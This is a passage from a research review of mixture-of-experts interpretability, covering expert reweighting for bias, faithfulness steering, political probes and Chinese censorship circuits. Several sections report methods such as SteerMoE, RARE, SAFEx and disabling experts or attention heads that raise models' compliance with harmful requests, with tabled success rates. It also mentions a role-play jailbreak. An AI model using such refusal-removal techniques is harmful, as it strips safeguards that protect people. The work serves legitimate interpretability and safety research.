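Compression research also gives reason to be wary of large shifts after heavy changes to experts. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* studied ways of shrinking Qwen3 and ERNIE, and found that merging experts made the models' fairness and safety behaviour the most unstable.

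The positive result in the first version may also have come from damage to the model. Lee and Choi reported that FARE lowered OLMoE's score by 4.4 points, but its perplexity nearly doubled, and random penalties lowered the score by more, 5.3 points on average. They also found that blocking the ten experts with the highest φ lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, by 6.3 points, and argued that the model's biases and its knowledge depend on the same experts. In the revised version, no set of blocked experts changed OLMoE's accuracy by more than 1.5 points, which leaves little evidence for that argument.

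TruthfulQA would not have revealed the damage from the inverted profile, because accuracy changed by no more than 1.7 points under any of the artificial profiles. OLMoE had little accuracy to lose, since it started at only about 25% on these multiple-choice questions, close to guessing.

#### Tests on generated text

A model could give stereotypical sentences the same probability as before and still write differently. Lee, Jang and Choi checked this by having the four altered models continue several kinds of prompt:

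- 1,353 openings about gender and race, which they scored for toxicity
- 220 openings about particular groups, in which they counted negative and stereotypical words
- contexts from StereoSet, another stereotype benchmark, where they measured whether the continuation had more words in common with a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical reference
- 594 openings that invite a stereotype, such as "Everyone knows that [group] people are"

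After correction for multiple testing, none of the 135 comparisons for each model was close to significant (the smallest corrected p-value was 0.65). Toxicity averaged less than 1% in every model, so the toxicity test could hardly have shown an improvement, but the other tests had more room for one.

The first version presented similar results as evidence that improving a model's fairness score on sentence probabilities doesn't make its writing fairer. That may be true, but the revised results aren't evidence for it, because the score barely improved.

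### How SteerMoE promotes and suppresses experts

Fayyaz and colleagues also start by counting how often the router selects each expert on two kinds of text. To study faithfulness, they took questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They gave the model each question twice, once after the passage that contains the answer and once alone, and counted experts over the tokens of the question. The score of an expert is:

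Δ = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the share of question tokens on which the expert runs when the passage is present, and p₂ is the share when it is absent. An expert with a p₁ of 18% and a p₂ of 10% has a Δ of 0.08. Unlike FARE's measure, Δ is signed. To make the model rely more on documents, SteerMoE promotes the experts with the highest Δ and suppresses those with the lowest.

It does this by overwriting the router's scores. It first converts them to log probabilities, then sets a promoted expert's score slightly above the highest in the layer and a suppressed expert's score slightly below the lowest. In the four-expert example, suppressing expert 2 gives it the lowest score, so the layer runs experts 1 and 3. Promoting expert 4 has a much larger effect. Its probability was only 0.03 and it would not have run, but now it supplies half of the layer's output. Fayyaz and colleagues found that promoting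 experts harms the fluency of Qwen3's text much sooner than suppressing them does.

They tested six models on five benchmarks in which a faithful answer often contradicts what the model has learned, plus an ordinary reading test, MCTest, as a control. The two models that Lee, Jang and Choi also tested show how much the results vary:

| Benchmark | What a faithful model does | Qwen3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
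| FaithEval, inconsistent | Points out that the documents disagree | 28% → 45% | 52% → 55% |
| FaithEval, unanswerable | Says that the document has no answer | 47% → 59% | 49% → 28% |
| FaithEval, counterfactual | Accepts an altered fact | 52% → 57% | 64% → 68% |
| CF-TriviaQA | Accepts an altered fact | 81% → 85% | 71% → 79% |
| MQuAKE | Accepts an altered fact | 81% → 97% | 47% → 74% |
| MCTest (control) | Answers correctly | 95% → 95% | 95% → 88% |

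The headline gain of 27 points is Mixtral's on MQuAKE. Across the six models and five faithfulness benchmarks, 25 of the 30 scores rose. The average gain was about 7 points, which is much smaller but still several times larger than any gain from FARE.

Mixtral became more likely to take an answer from the document but much worse at detecting when the document had none. This looks more like copying from the text than faithfulness. Qwen3 improved both when the document contained an answer and when it didn't, so "faithfulness" describes its change better.

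The choice of experts mattered in Qwen3. Suppressing the 500 experts that Δ ranked highest raised its MQuAKE score from 81% to 97%, while suppressing 500 chosen by log-odds ratio raised it only to 82%. The log-odds ratio favours rarely used experts because a few selections can give them a large ratio. Unlike FARE's effects, the gain from suppressing Δ's top experts grew steadily as the intervention got stronger, from 5 points with 100 experts to 12 with 200 and 16 with 500.

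Even so, 500 experts is 8% of Qwen3's total. In Mixtral, SteerMoE promoted ten experts and suppressed 100, altering 43% of the model's 256 experts, which is too many to call the behaviour localized.

To study safety, Fayyaz and colleagues paired harmful requests with either a refusal or an unsafe answer, and counted how often each expert was active during the reply. The largest gain was in Qwen3, where promoting only 15 experts raised safe responses from 7% to 27% on 60 harmful requests wrapped in a role-play prompt that usually gets past refusals. Qwen3 had already responded safely at least 98% of the time on the three plainer sets of requests.

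### Responding to a word and producing a behaviour

An expert that runs more often after "female" may do nothing to produce a stereotype. It might handle the grammar of an extra adjective, or supply accurate information about women in medicine. An expert that produces a stereotype would make a word such as "emotional" more likely after "female" than after "male". FARE's score doesn't measure this effect, because it depends only on how often the expert runs on the prompts.

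SteerMoE selects experts only partly by behaviour, which limits the advantage one might expect it to have. In the faithfulness experiment, the two versions of a question differ in their input, and the counts stop before the model answers, so Δ can't measure whether the model would have followed the document. In the safety experiment, the counts cover the reply, but the refusals came from a list of twelve stock sentences. Of the 50 experts most associated with safe replies in Qwen3, 45 are active on the word "Sorry", so on the routing evidence alone they could simply be experts on apologies.

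Only the intervention showed that these experts affect the model's output as well as respond to its input. The two studies have quite similar expert counts and differ mainly in what the researchers did next.

Still, SteerMoE's contrasts are closer to differences the model should act on. A document changes where the answer should come from, so a model that uses the document has to work differently when it has one. The word "female", by contrast, shouldn't change what a doctor is likely to say, and the experts that respond to it may mostly serve harmless functions.

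Nobody appears to have tested whether this accounts for the difference. Lee, Jang and Choi compared FARE with an earlier method for finding safety experts, but they applied that method to the same neutral and demographic prompts, so it also selected experts by their response to descriptors. A proper test would keep the descriptor fixed and vary the behaviour. Researchers could give a model two continuations of "The female doctor was", one stereotypical and one not, score experts over the continuations, and apply the same reweighting.

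There is also some evidence that steering experts selected by what a text is about can work, at least when the aim is better answers on the same subject. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) selects experts by subject and reports that steering them improves performance without any training.

### Other reasons for the different results

Refusing and following a document are each a single policy that a model can apply to many requests. A CrowS-Pairs score summarizes more than a thousand separate associations about different groups and traits. A few experts could plausibly implement a policy, while the associations might be scattered across the whole model.

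Individual associations can depend heavily on one expert. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, switching off a single expert cut the probability that "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" continues with "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. If stereotypes work the same way, each may involve different experts, and a single list of penalties would weaken some stereotypes and strengthen others. This fits the results in Qwen3, where reweighting changed the preferred sentence in 96 pairs but made 42 of them more stereotypical.

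This is a reasonable guess, and two findings are consistent with it. Dahlke and colleagues removed refusals from DeepSeek-R1 by switching off ten experts, and readable moral content is spread evenly across OLMoE's experts. But no study has compared a policy with a set of associations in the same model, using the same method to select and adjust experts.

*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding and translation requests with versions that induced the model to refuse, and measured the change in routing on a scale where 0 means no change. Refusal changed routing by only 0.03 for coding and 0.01 for translation, far less than switching between the two tasks did. One would expect a larger change if policies had dedicated experts.

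Zhang and colleagues conclude that routing depends mainly on a request's topic, and that a model can behave differently while using nearly the same experts. They warn that overriding the router may make answers less relevant and harm general ability. Their method changes the model's internal state only in directions that don't affect the router. It raised the average TruthfulQA score of six MoE models from 41.0% to 58.6%, so a model's truthfulness can change substantially without any deliberate change of experts.

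These findings don't contradict SteerMoE's results, because a small average change in routing can still include a few experts whose use changes a lot. But they suggest SteerMoE may work partly by forcing the model off its usual routes, rather than by selecting the experts it would normally use for the behaviour.

The interventions also differ in scale, which researchers have only partly tested. FARE reweighted experts in one to three layers, while SteerMoE can alter experts throughout the model. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* argues that specialization comes from combinations of experts across layers, in which case changes to a single layer might miss it. The tests that blocked experts across all layers are evidence against this explanation, but they blocked at most 30 experts, which is 0.5% of the total in Qwen3. SteerMoE needed 100 experts to gain 5 points on MQuAKE and 500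 to gain 16. It would be easy to block 500 experts chosen by φ and compare the results with blocking random sets of the same size.

Redundancy probably made FARE's smaller changes even less noticeable. Engmann and colleagues suggest that engineers can often remove experts safely because early layers are so redundant that almost any method of choosing which experts to remove works. Such redundancy would explain how a model can run different experts for 99% of its tokens and still prefer nearly all the same sentences.

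The studies also measured different things. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of two finished sentences, while SteerMoE's benchmarks score answers that the model writes. Lee, Jang and Choi partly tested whether this difference explains the results by running generation experiments. FARE had no detectable effect there either, so CrowS-Pairs is unlikely to have missed a large effect by relying on sentence probabilities.

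## Where dense models hold political content and political decisions

Only MoE models have experts that can be switched off or reweighted. In dense models, researchers have located and changed political behaviour through the residual stream, attention heads and feed-forward neurons. MoE models have these components too, so expert-level methods are worth using only if they change behaviour more precisely, or do less damage, than the methods already available for dense models.

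### A partisan direction

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a steering direction for party politics in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a dense model. Tam ran the model on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each tweet, and trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to predict the author's party.

Tam scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes on the first five layers scored between 0.53 and 0.70, the probe on layer 14 passed 0.92, and probes on later layers reached 0.945. At layer 18, the average scores of the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. When asked directly, the model named the correct party only 64.4% of the time, so its layers contain more partisan information than its answers show.

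That information may not be about stance. The two parties tweet about different subjects and in different styles, so a probe could do well by learning which party talks about border security, without picking up anyone's opinion on it. The tweets also come from a limited number of politicians, and a probe could learn their personal habits.

Steering is a better test. Tam pushed the hidden state along the direction at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues, using a vector 15% to 30% as long as the hidden state. Given "Medicare for All would", the model promised more equitable care after a push to the left and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right.

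Other examples are less clear. Pushing the model left and pushing it right both produced opposition to repealing Obamacare, and pushing it left produced an attack on packing the Supreme Court, a proposal associated with Democrats. With the direction removed, the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument about physicians' autonomy. Several completions attributed invented statements to real politicians. The direction clearly affects what the model writes about politics, but the examples don't show how often it reverses a stance.

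A direction also doesn't show which component supplied the partisan information. Every attention layer and feed-forward network up to layer 18 adds to the residual stream, so any of them could be the source.

### Attention heads and political neurons

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its own vector to the residual stream. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered dense models through these heads. They averaged each head's activations separately for two opposing political classes of text, then added the difference between the averages while the model generated its answer.

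They measured the result with the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions and places the answers on an economic and a social axis. They first gave it to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the surrounding prompt. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, though less consistently in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian. Steering then shifted the answers in all five languages they tried: English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

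The test measures stance more directly than Tam's tweets do, but a vector that made a model more inclined to agree with any statement could also move its position. Attention heads can shift an answer even if the model doesn't normally form it there, so the result shows that attention is a usable place to intervene, not that political views are located there.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked in the feed-forward networks instead. They wanted to explain why training a model to take right-wing positions on one topic, such as race, also moves its positions on others, such as the economy. For each of six topics, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They then ran both copies on the same text and scored each neuron by how differently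 it responded:

score = √(average over tokens of (a_right − a_left)²)

Here a_right and a_left are the neuron's activations in the two copies. A neuron whose activation differs by 0.3 on half the tokens and not at all on the rest scores about 0.21. Because the text is identical, the score can't reflect a difference in topic or vocabulary between two sets of prompts, an advantage over most of the expert counts.

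In the four models tested, two from Llama and two from Qwen2.5, about 4.35% of neurons scored above a threshold on all six topics and were counted as general political neurons. About 0.65% passed on some topics but not all and were counted as topic-specific. That label is too narrow, because a neuron that passed on five of the six topics would count as specific to each of the five.

To test whether these neurons affect stance, Zhang and colleagues copied their activations from a right-leaning model into the original model while it wrote its answers. Copying the general neurons moved Llama-3.1-8B to the right across political topics, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly changed its stance on the topic in question. This is good evidence that changing these neurons' activations can shift the model's stance, but weaker evidence that the original model's stance depends on them, since they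 were chosen for having the largest differences between two models trained to disagree.

Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning still let the model learn the new stance on the intended topic, but it reduced the spillover to other topics by only 20% on average.

In an MoE model, nearly all neurons of this kind would be inside experts. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons. If 4.35% of them were political and spread evenly, every expert would have about 33, and no expert would look more political than the others. If they were concentrated, a few experts would have hundreds. Running the same comparison on left- and right-leaning copies of an MoE model would show whether the neurons are spread out or concentrated, but nobody appears to have done it.

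### Moral foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers seven pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Six pairs are dense and the seventh, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is mixture-of-experts, so this is one of the few studies to apply the same residual-stream method to both designs.

They wrote roughly 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and roughly 200 more that break a social convention but no moral rule. To get a direction for care, for example, they subtracted the model's average activation on the social-convention scenarios from its average on the care scenarios.

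The directions only weakly separated moral from non-moral posts on Reddit. At the best layer of each base model, the median AUC for a moral foundation ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. Tam's 0.945 can't be fairly compared with these figures, because that probe was trained on the same kind of text it classified, whereas these directions were derived from invented scenarios and tested on real posts.

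Yu and colleagues then added each direction to the residual stream while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose and fell roughly linearly with the amount added. This test was lenient, since a combination passed if any single layer showed the pattern. The changes were also modest. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector 20% as long as the hidden state raised the score by about 0.28 on a five-point scale.

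Both failures, for care and authority, occurred in the instruction-following Qwen3-30B-A3B. The cause may be the measurement rather than the MoE design. Yu and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities of the option tokens, and by this method the unmodified model scored 26.45% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The base version scored 76.25% and passed on all five foundations. If this method doesn't capture the instruction-following model's answers to exam questions, it probably doesn't capture that model's moral ratings either.

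Steering the models' morality had little reliable effect on their politics. Yu and colleagues steered models from authority towards care, which should make them more liberal, and asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Four models moved in the expected direction, six moved the other way, and four showed no measurable change. The researchers suggest that a single question is noisy and that training suppresses explicit political self-description. A component that affects moral ratings therefore may not affect political stance.

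### The same detection, different answers

None of these studies explains why a model that recognizes a sensitive question refuses it, answers it or repeats an official line. Greg Frank addressed this gap in two papers on Chinese political censorship. The earlier one, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compares what models detect with how they respond.

Frank showed that a perfect probe score can mean little. Probes distinguished 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 controls with 100% accuracy in all nine models tested. In Qwen3-8B, they also scored 100% on food versus technology, and even on randomly assigned labels, because a probe with 4,096 inputs can separate any 48 examples it was trained on. A useful test is to train the probe on five sensitive topics and test it on a sixth. Probes trained on random labels then score about 50%, while those trained on the real labels scored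 at least 93.8% in the eight models Frank tested this way. The probes on OLMoE's experts avoided this particular problem because Reblitz-Richardson tested them on new sentences.

Four of these models gave very different answers to the same sensitive questions in Chinese. Human reviewers labelled 32 answers from each model:

| Model | Probe accuracy on a new topic | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
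|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 93.8% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

An answer could get more than one label. The DeepSeek model here is a small dense model trained on R1's outputs, not R1 itself. A probe would detect political sensitivity about equally well in GLM, which mostly gave accurate answers, and in Qwen2.5, which almost always gave propaganda.

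Counting refusals would miss censorship in newer Qwen models, as it does in R1. On 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused four, while two Qwen3.5 models refused none. But an automated judge gave the Qwen3.5 answers the maximum score for following the Chinese government's narrative.

#### Removing the political direction

Frank tested whether detection matters for behaviour by changing the political direction v in the hidden state h:

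h′ = h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1, this removes the direction. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals remained at α = 2 and disappeared at α = 8. The model then often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Of 96 responses across the strengths tested, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, and 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that the model's knowledge of these events is entangled with its censorship of them.

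The strengths used complicate this conclusion. At α = 2 the formula reverses the component along the direction, and at α = 8 the reversed component is seven times as large as the original. The refusals therefore ended after a strong push in the opposite direction, which could itself have caused the wrong answers. Frank treated a direction for harmful requests similarly and got no wrong events, so the effect is probably specific to the political direction. But the experiment doesn't show what simply removing the direction would do.

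Frank also reports that the intervention "removes censorship" in the other three models and makes them answer accurately. In the human ratings, however, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four.

Political and harmful content had nearly unrelated directions in four of the five models compared, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.07 (1 would mean the same direction). In GLM-4-9B, the similarity reached 0.93 with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 with a broader set at the same layer. If R1 resembles those four models, it may recognize political and harmful requests separately, even if the same experts later help produce both kinds of refusal.

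### A gate and its amplifiers

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for the components that turn detection of a topic into refusal, and called this step "policy routing". The term refers to a path of influence inside the model, from recognizing a topic to choosing a response. It is unrelated to the router in an MoE layer, and the three models analysed in detail (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B) are all dense.

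Frank describes two roles for attention heads. A gate responds to sensitive content by writing a signal into the residual stream, and amplifiers in later layers strengthen that signal toward refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the proposed gate is head 17 in layer 17, just after the layers where political sensitivity becomes readable. It attends to the relevant word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on matched neutral prompts. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to depend on the gate's signal rather than on the topic.

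Frank used four methods to find these heads, and they ranked the gate very differently:

| Method | What it measures | Result for the gate in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | How much a head's own output favours refusal words over the start of an ordinary answer | 292nd of 1,152 heads |
| Directional intervention | How weakening the political direction in a head changes the probability of an ordinary answer | 6th, with an effect of 1.8%; the top head had 8.8% |
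| Interchange | What happens when a head's activation is swapped between a sensitive and a neutral prompt | Strongest combined effect of the ten heads tested |
| Knockout | How removing the head changes what later heads contribute | Five of six tested heads contributed less |

Direct attribution counts only what a head itself adds to the final output. Suppose a gate adds 0.01 to the score for refusing and causes 20 later heads to add 0.05 each. Direct attribution assigns the gate about 1% of the 1.01 total, although removing the gate would eliminate the whole signal. The gate in Qwen3-8B also contributes less than 1% directly, but so does each amplifier Frank tested. The largest direct contributions come from other heads near the end of the model.

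The real gate has a much weaker effect than the one in this example. The model is less likely to give a neutral prompt's ordinary answer after the matching sensitive prompt. Replacing the gate's activation on the sensitive prompt with its activation on the neutral one closed only 1.13% of this gap, and the reverse swap reproduced 0.34% of it. None of 10,000 randomized comparisons produced a combined effect as large, so the effect is real, but the word "gate" suggests more control than the head has. Qwen3-8B refused only nine of the 120 sensitive prompts, so the analysis mostly measures its tendency towards refusal on prompts it did not refuse.

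The gates in the other two models had larger effects. The first swap closed 3.4% of the gap in Phi-4-mini and 8.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the gate weakened three of five later heads in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

#### Effects on actual refusals

Frank tested the heads' effect on written answers most carefully in Phi-4-mini, using harmful requests rather than political ones. People who did not know which heads had been disabled judged 33 answers for each condition:

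| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Changing ten heads ended about three-quarters of the refusals, compared with about half or less for the ten experts in R1. The models and requests are too different for this comparison to show that heads matter more than experts, but the result sets a demanding standard. Like Siddiky's test on Mixtral, the experiment lacks a comparison with randomly chosen components. Changing the groups of five and seven heads had little effect, which partly makes up for this.

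In Gemma-2-2B, a similar intervention on groups of heads reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to only 29 of 30. Two models can therefore show the same pattern in internal measurements even when the intervention has very different effects on their behaviour.

### What counting experts could miss

Feed-forward networks, which experts replace in MoE models, accounted for about 23% of the direct attribution in Qwen3-8B. If an MoE model had the same split, most of the direct signal for refusal would come from attention. The figure is only a rough guide, because direct attribution misses the indirect effects of both feed-forward networks and the gate. Frank also found in other tests that feed-forward networks matter a good deal.

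An attention head could also make a decision that an expert only carries out, and the expert would look responsible for it. Suppose a head in layer 20 of R1 detects a question about Tiananmen and adds a signal to the residual stream. In response to that signal, the router in layer 25 selects an expert that helps write apologies. The expert would then run more often on refused questions, and switching it off might end some refusals, as Dahlke and colleagues found. But the head would have made the decision five layers earlier, and the same signal might also lead other experts to produce a canned political answer.

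Researchers could check this in R1 by swapping attention-head activations between refused and answered questions, then recording whether the ten experts still run. If the swap stopped both the refusals and the experts, the experts would be downstream of the decision. If it stopped only the refusals, the experts probably track the topic.

*RARE* found that refusing barely changed routing on coding and translation requests, and the result was much the same for harmful ones. The researchers gave MoE models a harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, then compared the eight most used experts in each layer. The two replies shared 7.84 of the eight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 7.18 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Refusals of two different requests shared fewer, 5.79 and 6.71. Because these lists are averaged over a whole reply, they could still hide an expert that matters at one token, such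 as the first word of an apology.

### How steering changes the choice of experts

Methods from dense models don't transfer to MoE models without complications. The router calculates its scores from the hidden state h by multiplying it by a matrix R. Adding a steering vector v therefore changes the scores as well:

R(h + v) = Rh + Rv

If Rv lowers the second score by 0.5 and raises the third by 1 in the layer whose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the scores become 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, so expert 3 runs instead of expert 2. The researchers meant to change what the model represents, but they have also changed which experts process it. The layer's altered output can then change which experts the routers in later layers choose.

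Zhang and colleagues found that this can make steering much less effective. They applied four methods designed for dense models to Mixtral to try to make it comply with harmful requests. The methods succeeded 9.5% of the time on average, compared with 51.8% when the researchers forced Mixtral to keep the experts it would have used without steering.

RARE keeps the routing stable without fixing the experts by hand. It removes every part of the steering vector v that would change the router's scores, so that Rv = 0. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden state has 2,048 dimensions and the router produces 128 scores, so a vector can change the hidden state in at least 1,920 dimensions without affecting the router. Later layers can reintroduce a difference, so RARE also runs the model once without steering and corrects the hidden state in selected later layers to match the original router scores.

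Across six MoE models, these steps raised the average success of one steering method from 14.6% to 53.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two steps. The first would remove only about 6% of a random vector's squared length in Qwen3, so the correction in later layers may account for much of the gain, unless steering vectors affect the router far more than random ones do.

Yu and colleagues successfully steered the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on all five moral foundations without this protection. They changed one layer at one token and read the answer immediately. RARE changed 30 of the model's 48 layers, giving routing errors more chance to accumulate.

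RARE also offers a way to test whether a political decision depends on which experts are selected. If a steering vector stops a model refusing political questions only when the router can select different experts, the change of experts is probably part of the cause. If it works equally well with the routing fixed, the model can change its decision without changing experts. Even then, the selected experts would process an altered input, so they could still contribute.

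### Comparisons on the same models

The RARE study contains the most direct comparison of expert-level and dense-model methods, with the same six MoE models and the same harmful requests. It measured how often each method made a model comply, and how much general knowledge the model kept on 228 questions from MMLU:

| Method | What it changes | Average compliance | Average MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
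| None | Nothing | 8.9% | 77.8% |
| RepE | Hidden state, router unprotected | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| SAFEx | Switches off safety-related experts | 32.0% | 50.1% |
| SteerMoE | Promotes or suppresses experts | 46.3% | 64.5% |
| RARE | Hidden state, router protected | 53.3% | 67.8% |

Changing experts with SteerMoE worked much better than ordinary steering, and RARE worked somewhat better still. But RARE's lead comes mainly from DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3. SteerMoE did better on Phi-mini and GPT-oss, and the two methods were practically equal on Mixtral. SteerMoE was also used with a jailbreak prompt, so its figure overstates what changing the experts achieves alone.

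RARE's result depends heavily on how it calculates the steering vector. Zhang and colleagues tried five ways and used the most successful one in this comparison. The simplest, the difference between two averages, reached only 21.5% even with the router protected. Gurgurov and colleagues used this kind of vector, as did Yu and colleagues. On this task, expert-level methods therefore beat the usual way of steering dense models, but not the best version adapted to MoE models.

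For political and moral behaviour, nobody appears to have run both kinds of method on the same model and task:

| Behaviour | Expert-level evidence | Evidence from other components |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing questions about Chinese politics | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B and other small dense models |
| Declining to take a political position | Four MoE models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B | No test on the same questions |
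| Taking a side on a political question | None | Llama, Qwen and Aya dense models |
| Representing or applying moral foundations | OLMoE, probes only | Six dense pairs and Qwen3-30B-A3B |

Nor does anyone appear to have tried a steering direction on the five MoE models in which reweighting experts barely changed stereotypes.

The easiest comparison would use Qwen3-30B-A3B and the opinion questions from te Lintelo and colleagues. Researchers could calculate a steering vector from the same two groups of questions, apply it with and without protecting the router, and see whether it makes the model decline to answer as often as reweighting did, with a smaller loss of general ability. Swapping attention heads on those questions would then show whether the refusal is already determined before the experts that te Lintelo and colleagues adjusted.

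## What an audit of experts could add to oversight

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether particular experts push a model's answers to the left or to the right. In the closest work, te Lintelo and colleagues used the router to make models take political positions less often. That changes the response policy but doesn't show which side a model takes. The methods for a direct test already exist, and anyone with enough hardware could run one on an open model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B or DeepSeek-V3.

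### Prompts that vary one thing at a time

An auditor could choose 60 contested policies and write prompts about each one, varying the side (for or against), the requested action and the language. With three actions and three languages, that makes 60 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 1,080 prompts.

An audit could compare an expert's activity while the model translates a passage that takes one side on a policy, writes an argument for that side, and answers a question about whether to adopt or reject the policy. If the expert is as active when the model translates a case for rent control as when it writes one, the expert is probably responding to the content of the text. The model's answer to the question reveals its own stance, and asking both whether to adopt the policy and whether to reject it shows if the model just tends to say yes.

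The left should favour half of the policies, such as rent control, and the right should favour the other half, such as a cut in inheritance tax. Otherwise an expert that helps the model write approvingly about anything could look left-wing. Another 20 disputes, on non-political questions such as whether offices should be open-plan, would add 360 prompts and show whether an expert responds to argument in general. Some prompts should involve no dispute. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of partisanship in a dense model, includes one about the best way to cook a steak.

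The prompts being compared also have to match in wording and length. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, each in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed, and the Chinese and foreign versions both averaged 55.5 words. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in fictional places, a gap that wording and length can't explain.

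An expert could respond to the word "Beijing" without having anything to do with refusing. An auditor could check for this by comparing refused and answered requests that all concern Beijing. Liu and colleagues' requests make this possible because they also vary in whether they involve organizing other people or only expressing an opinion, and in whether they support or oppose the government. Dahlke and colleagues did not make this comparison in their experiment on R1.

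### Looking for experts among thousands of candidates

For every token, the auditor would record which experts the router selects and what each one adds to the residual stream. Selection counts alone could mislead, as Siddiky's results for Mixtral suggest, and the average router weight that Wang and colleagues use ignores the expert's output. For stance, the direction of the output matters most, so the auditor should average each expert's weighted output separately for left-wing and right-wing answers and subtract one average from the other:

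d = average of gE(u) over left-wing answers − average of gE(u) over right-wing answers

If an expert is involved in stance, its d should point in a similar direction for rent control, inheritance tax and most of the other policies.

At a 5% threshold, a test of the 14,848 routed experts in DeepSeek-V3 would flag about 742 by chance even if none responded to stance. If 50 experts do respond and the test detects 40 of them, it would also flag about 740 of the others, so only about 5% of the 780 flagged experts would actually respond to stance.

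The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. That gives 0.05 / 14,848, or about 0.0000034, and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and aims to keep false positives to 5% of the list. If 40 experts make the list, its threshold is 40 times Bonferroni's, or about 0.00013, and about two of the 40 are expected to be false positives.

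The tokens in an answer depend on each other, so collecting more of them doesn't help much, and the auditor should count policies instead. If an expert has no connection with stance, its output is as likely to lean one way as the other on each policy. With 18 policies, it would lean the same way on all of them by chance about once in 130,000 cases, which is still too often to pass the Bonferroni threshold. Liu and colleagues used 18 topics, which was plenty for comparing refusal rates but would be too few for searching all the experts in DeepSeek-V3 this way.

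Splitting the policies into two groups makes the search easier. The auditor could use 30 policies to choose the 100 most promising experts and predict which way each one leans, then test those predictions on the other 30. With only 100 tests, the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.0005, and an expert passes if it leans the predicted way on at least 25 of the 30 test policies. Without the split, it would have to lean the same way on at least 28 of 30. The split also prevents the auditor from testing experts on the same policies used to choose them.

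### Switching the candidates off

The experts that pass would still only be correlated with stance. The next step is to switch them off while the model answers new questions, and compare the result with switching off other experts that are used equally often.

The choice of comparison can change the result a lot, as Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found for religious vocabulary. They recorded which expert the router ranked first in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B for Chinese words about religion. Then they raised those experts' router scores in 16 middle layers while the model continued neutral English prompts such as "Let me tell you about". The total probability of a list of English religion words rose from about 0.1% to 0.8%.

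| Comparison experts | Religion words, main list | Religion words, second list |
|---|---|---|
| Matched for how often they run | 3.7 times as likely | 7.4 times as likely |
| Matched for the length of their output | 6.6 times as likely | 1.5 times as likely |

The effect remains in both comparisons, but on the second list it mostly disappears when the comparison experts have outputs of similar length. An audit should therefore match for both and use many sets of comparison experts. With 99 sets, an effect larger than that of every set would occur by chance one time in 100.

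Athmaram and colleagues also show why an audit has to score finished answers. Promoting the experts for money made money words 3.6 times as likely as promoting random experts did, but money words still made up only about 1% of the words the model wrote. Promoting experts for a format had a much larger effect. When the researchers sent a colon in Python code to the experts that usually handle colons in clock times, the share of digits in the continuation rose from 9% to 79%. Promoting those experts for only the first four tokens still raised it to 60%, apparently because each digit makes another digit more likely.

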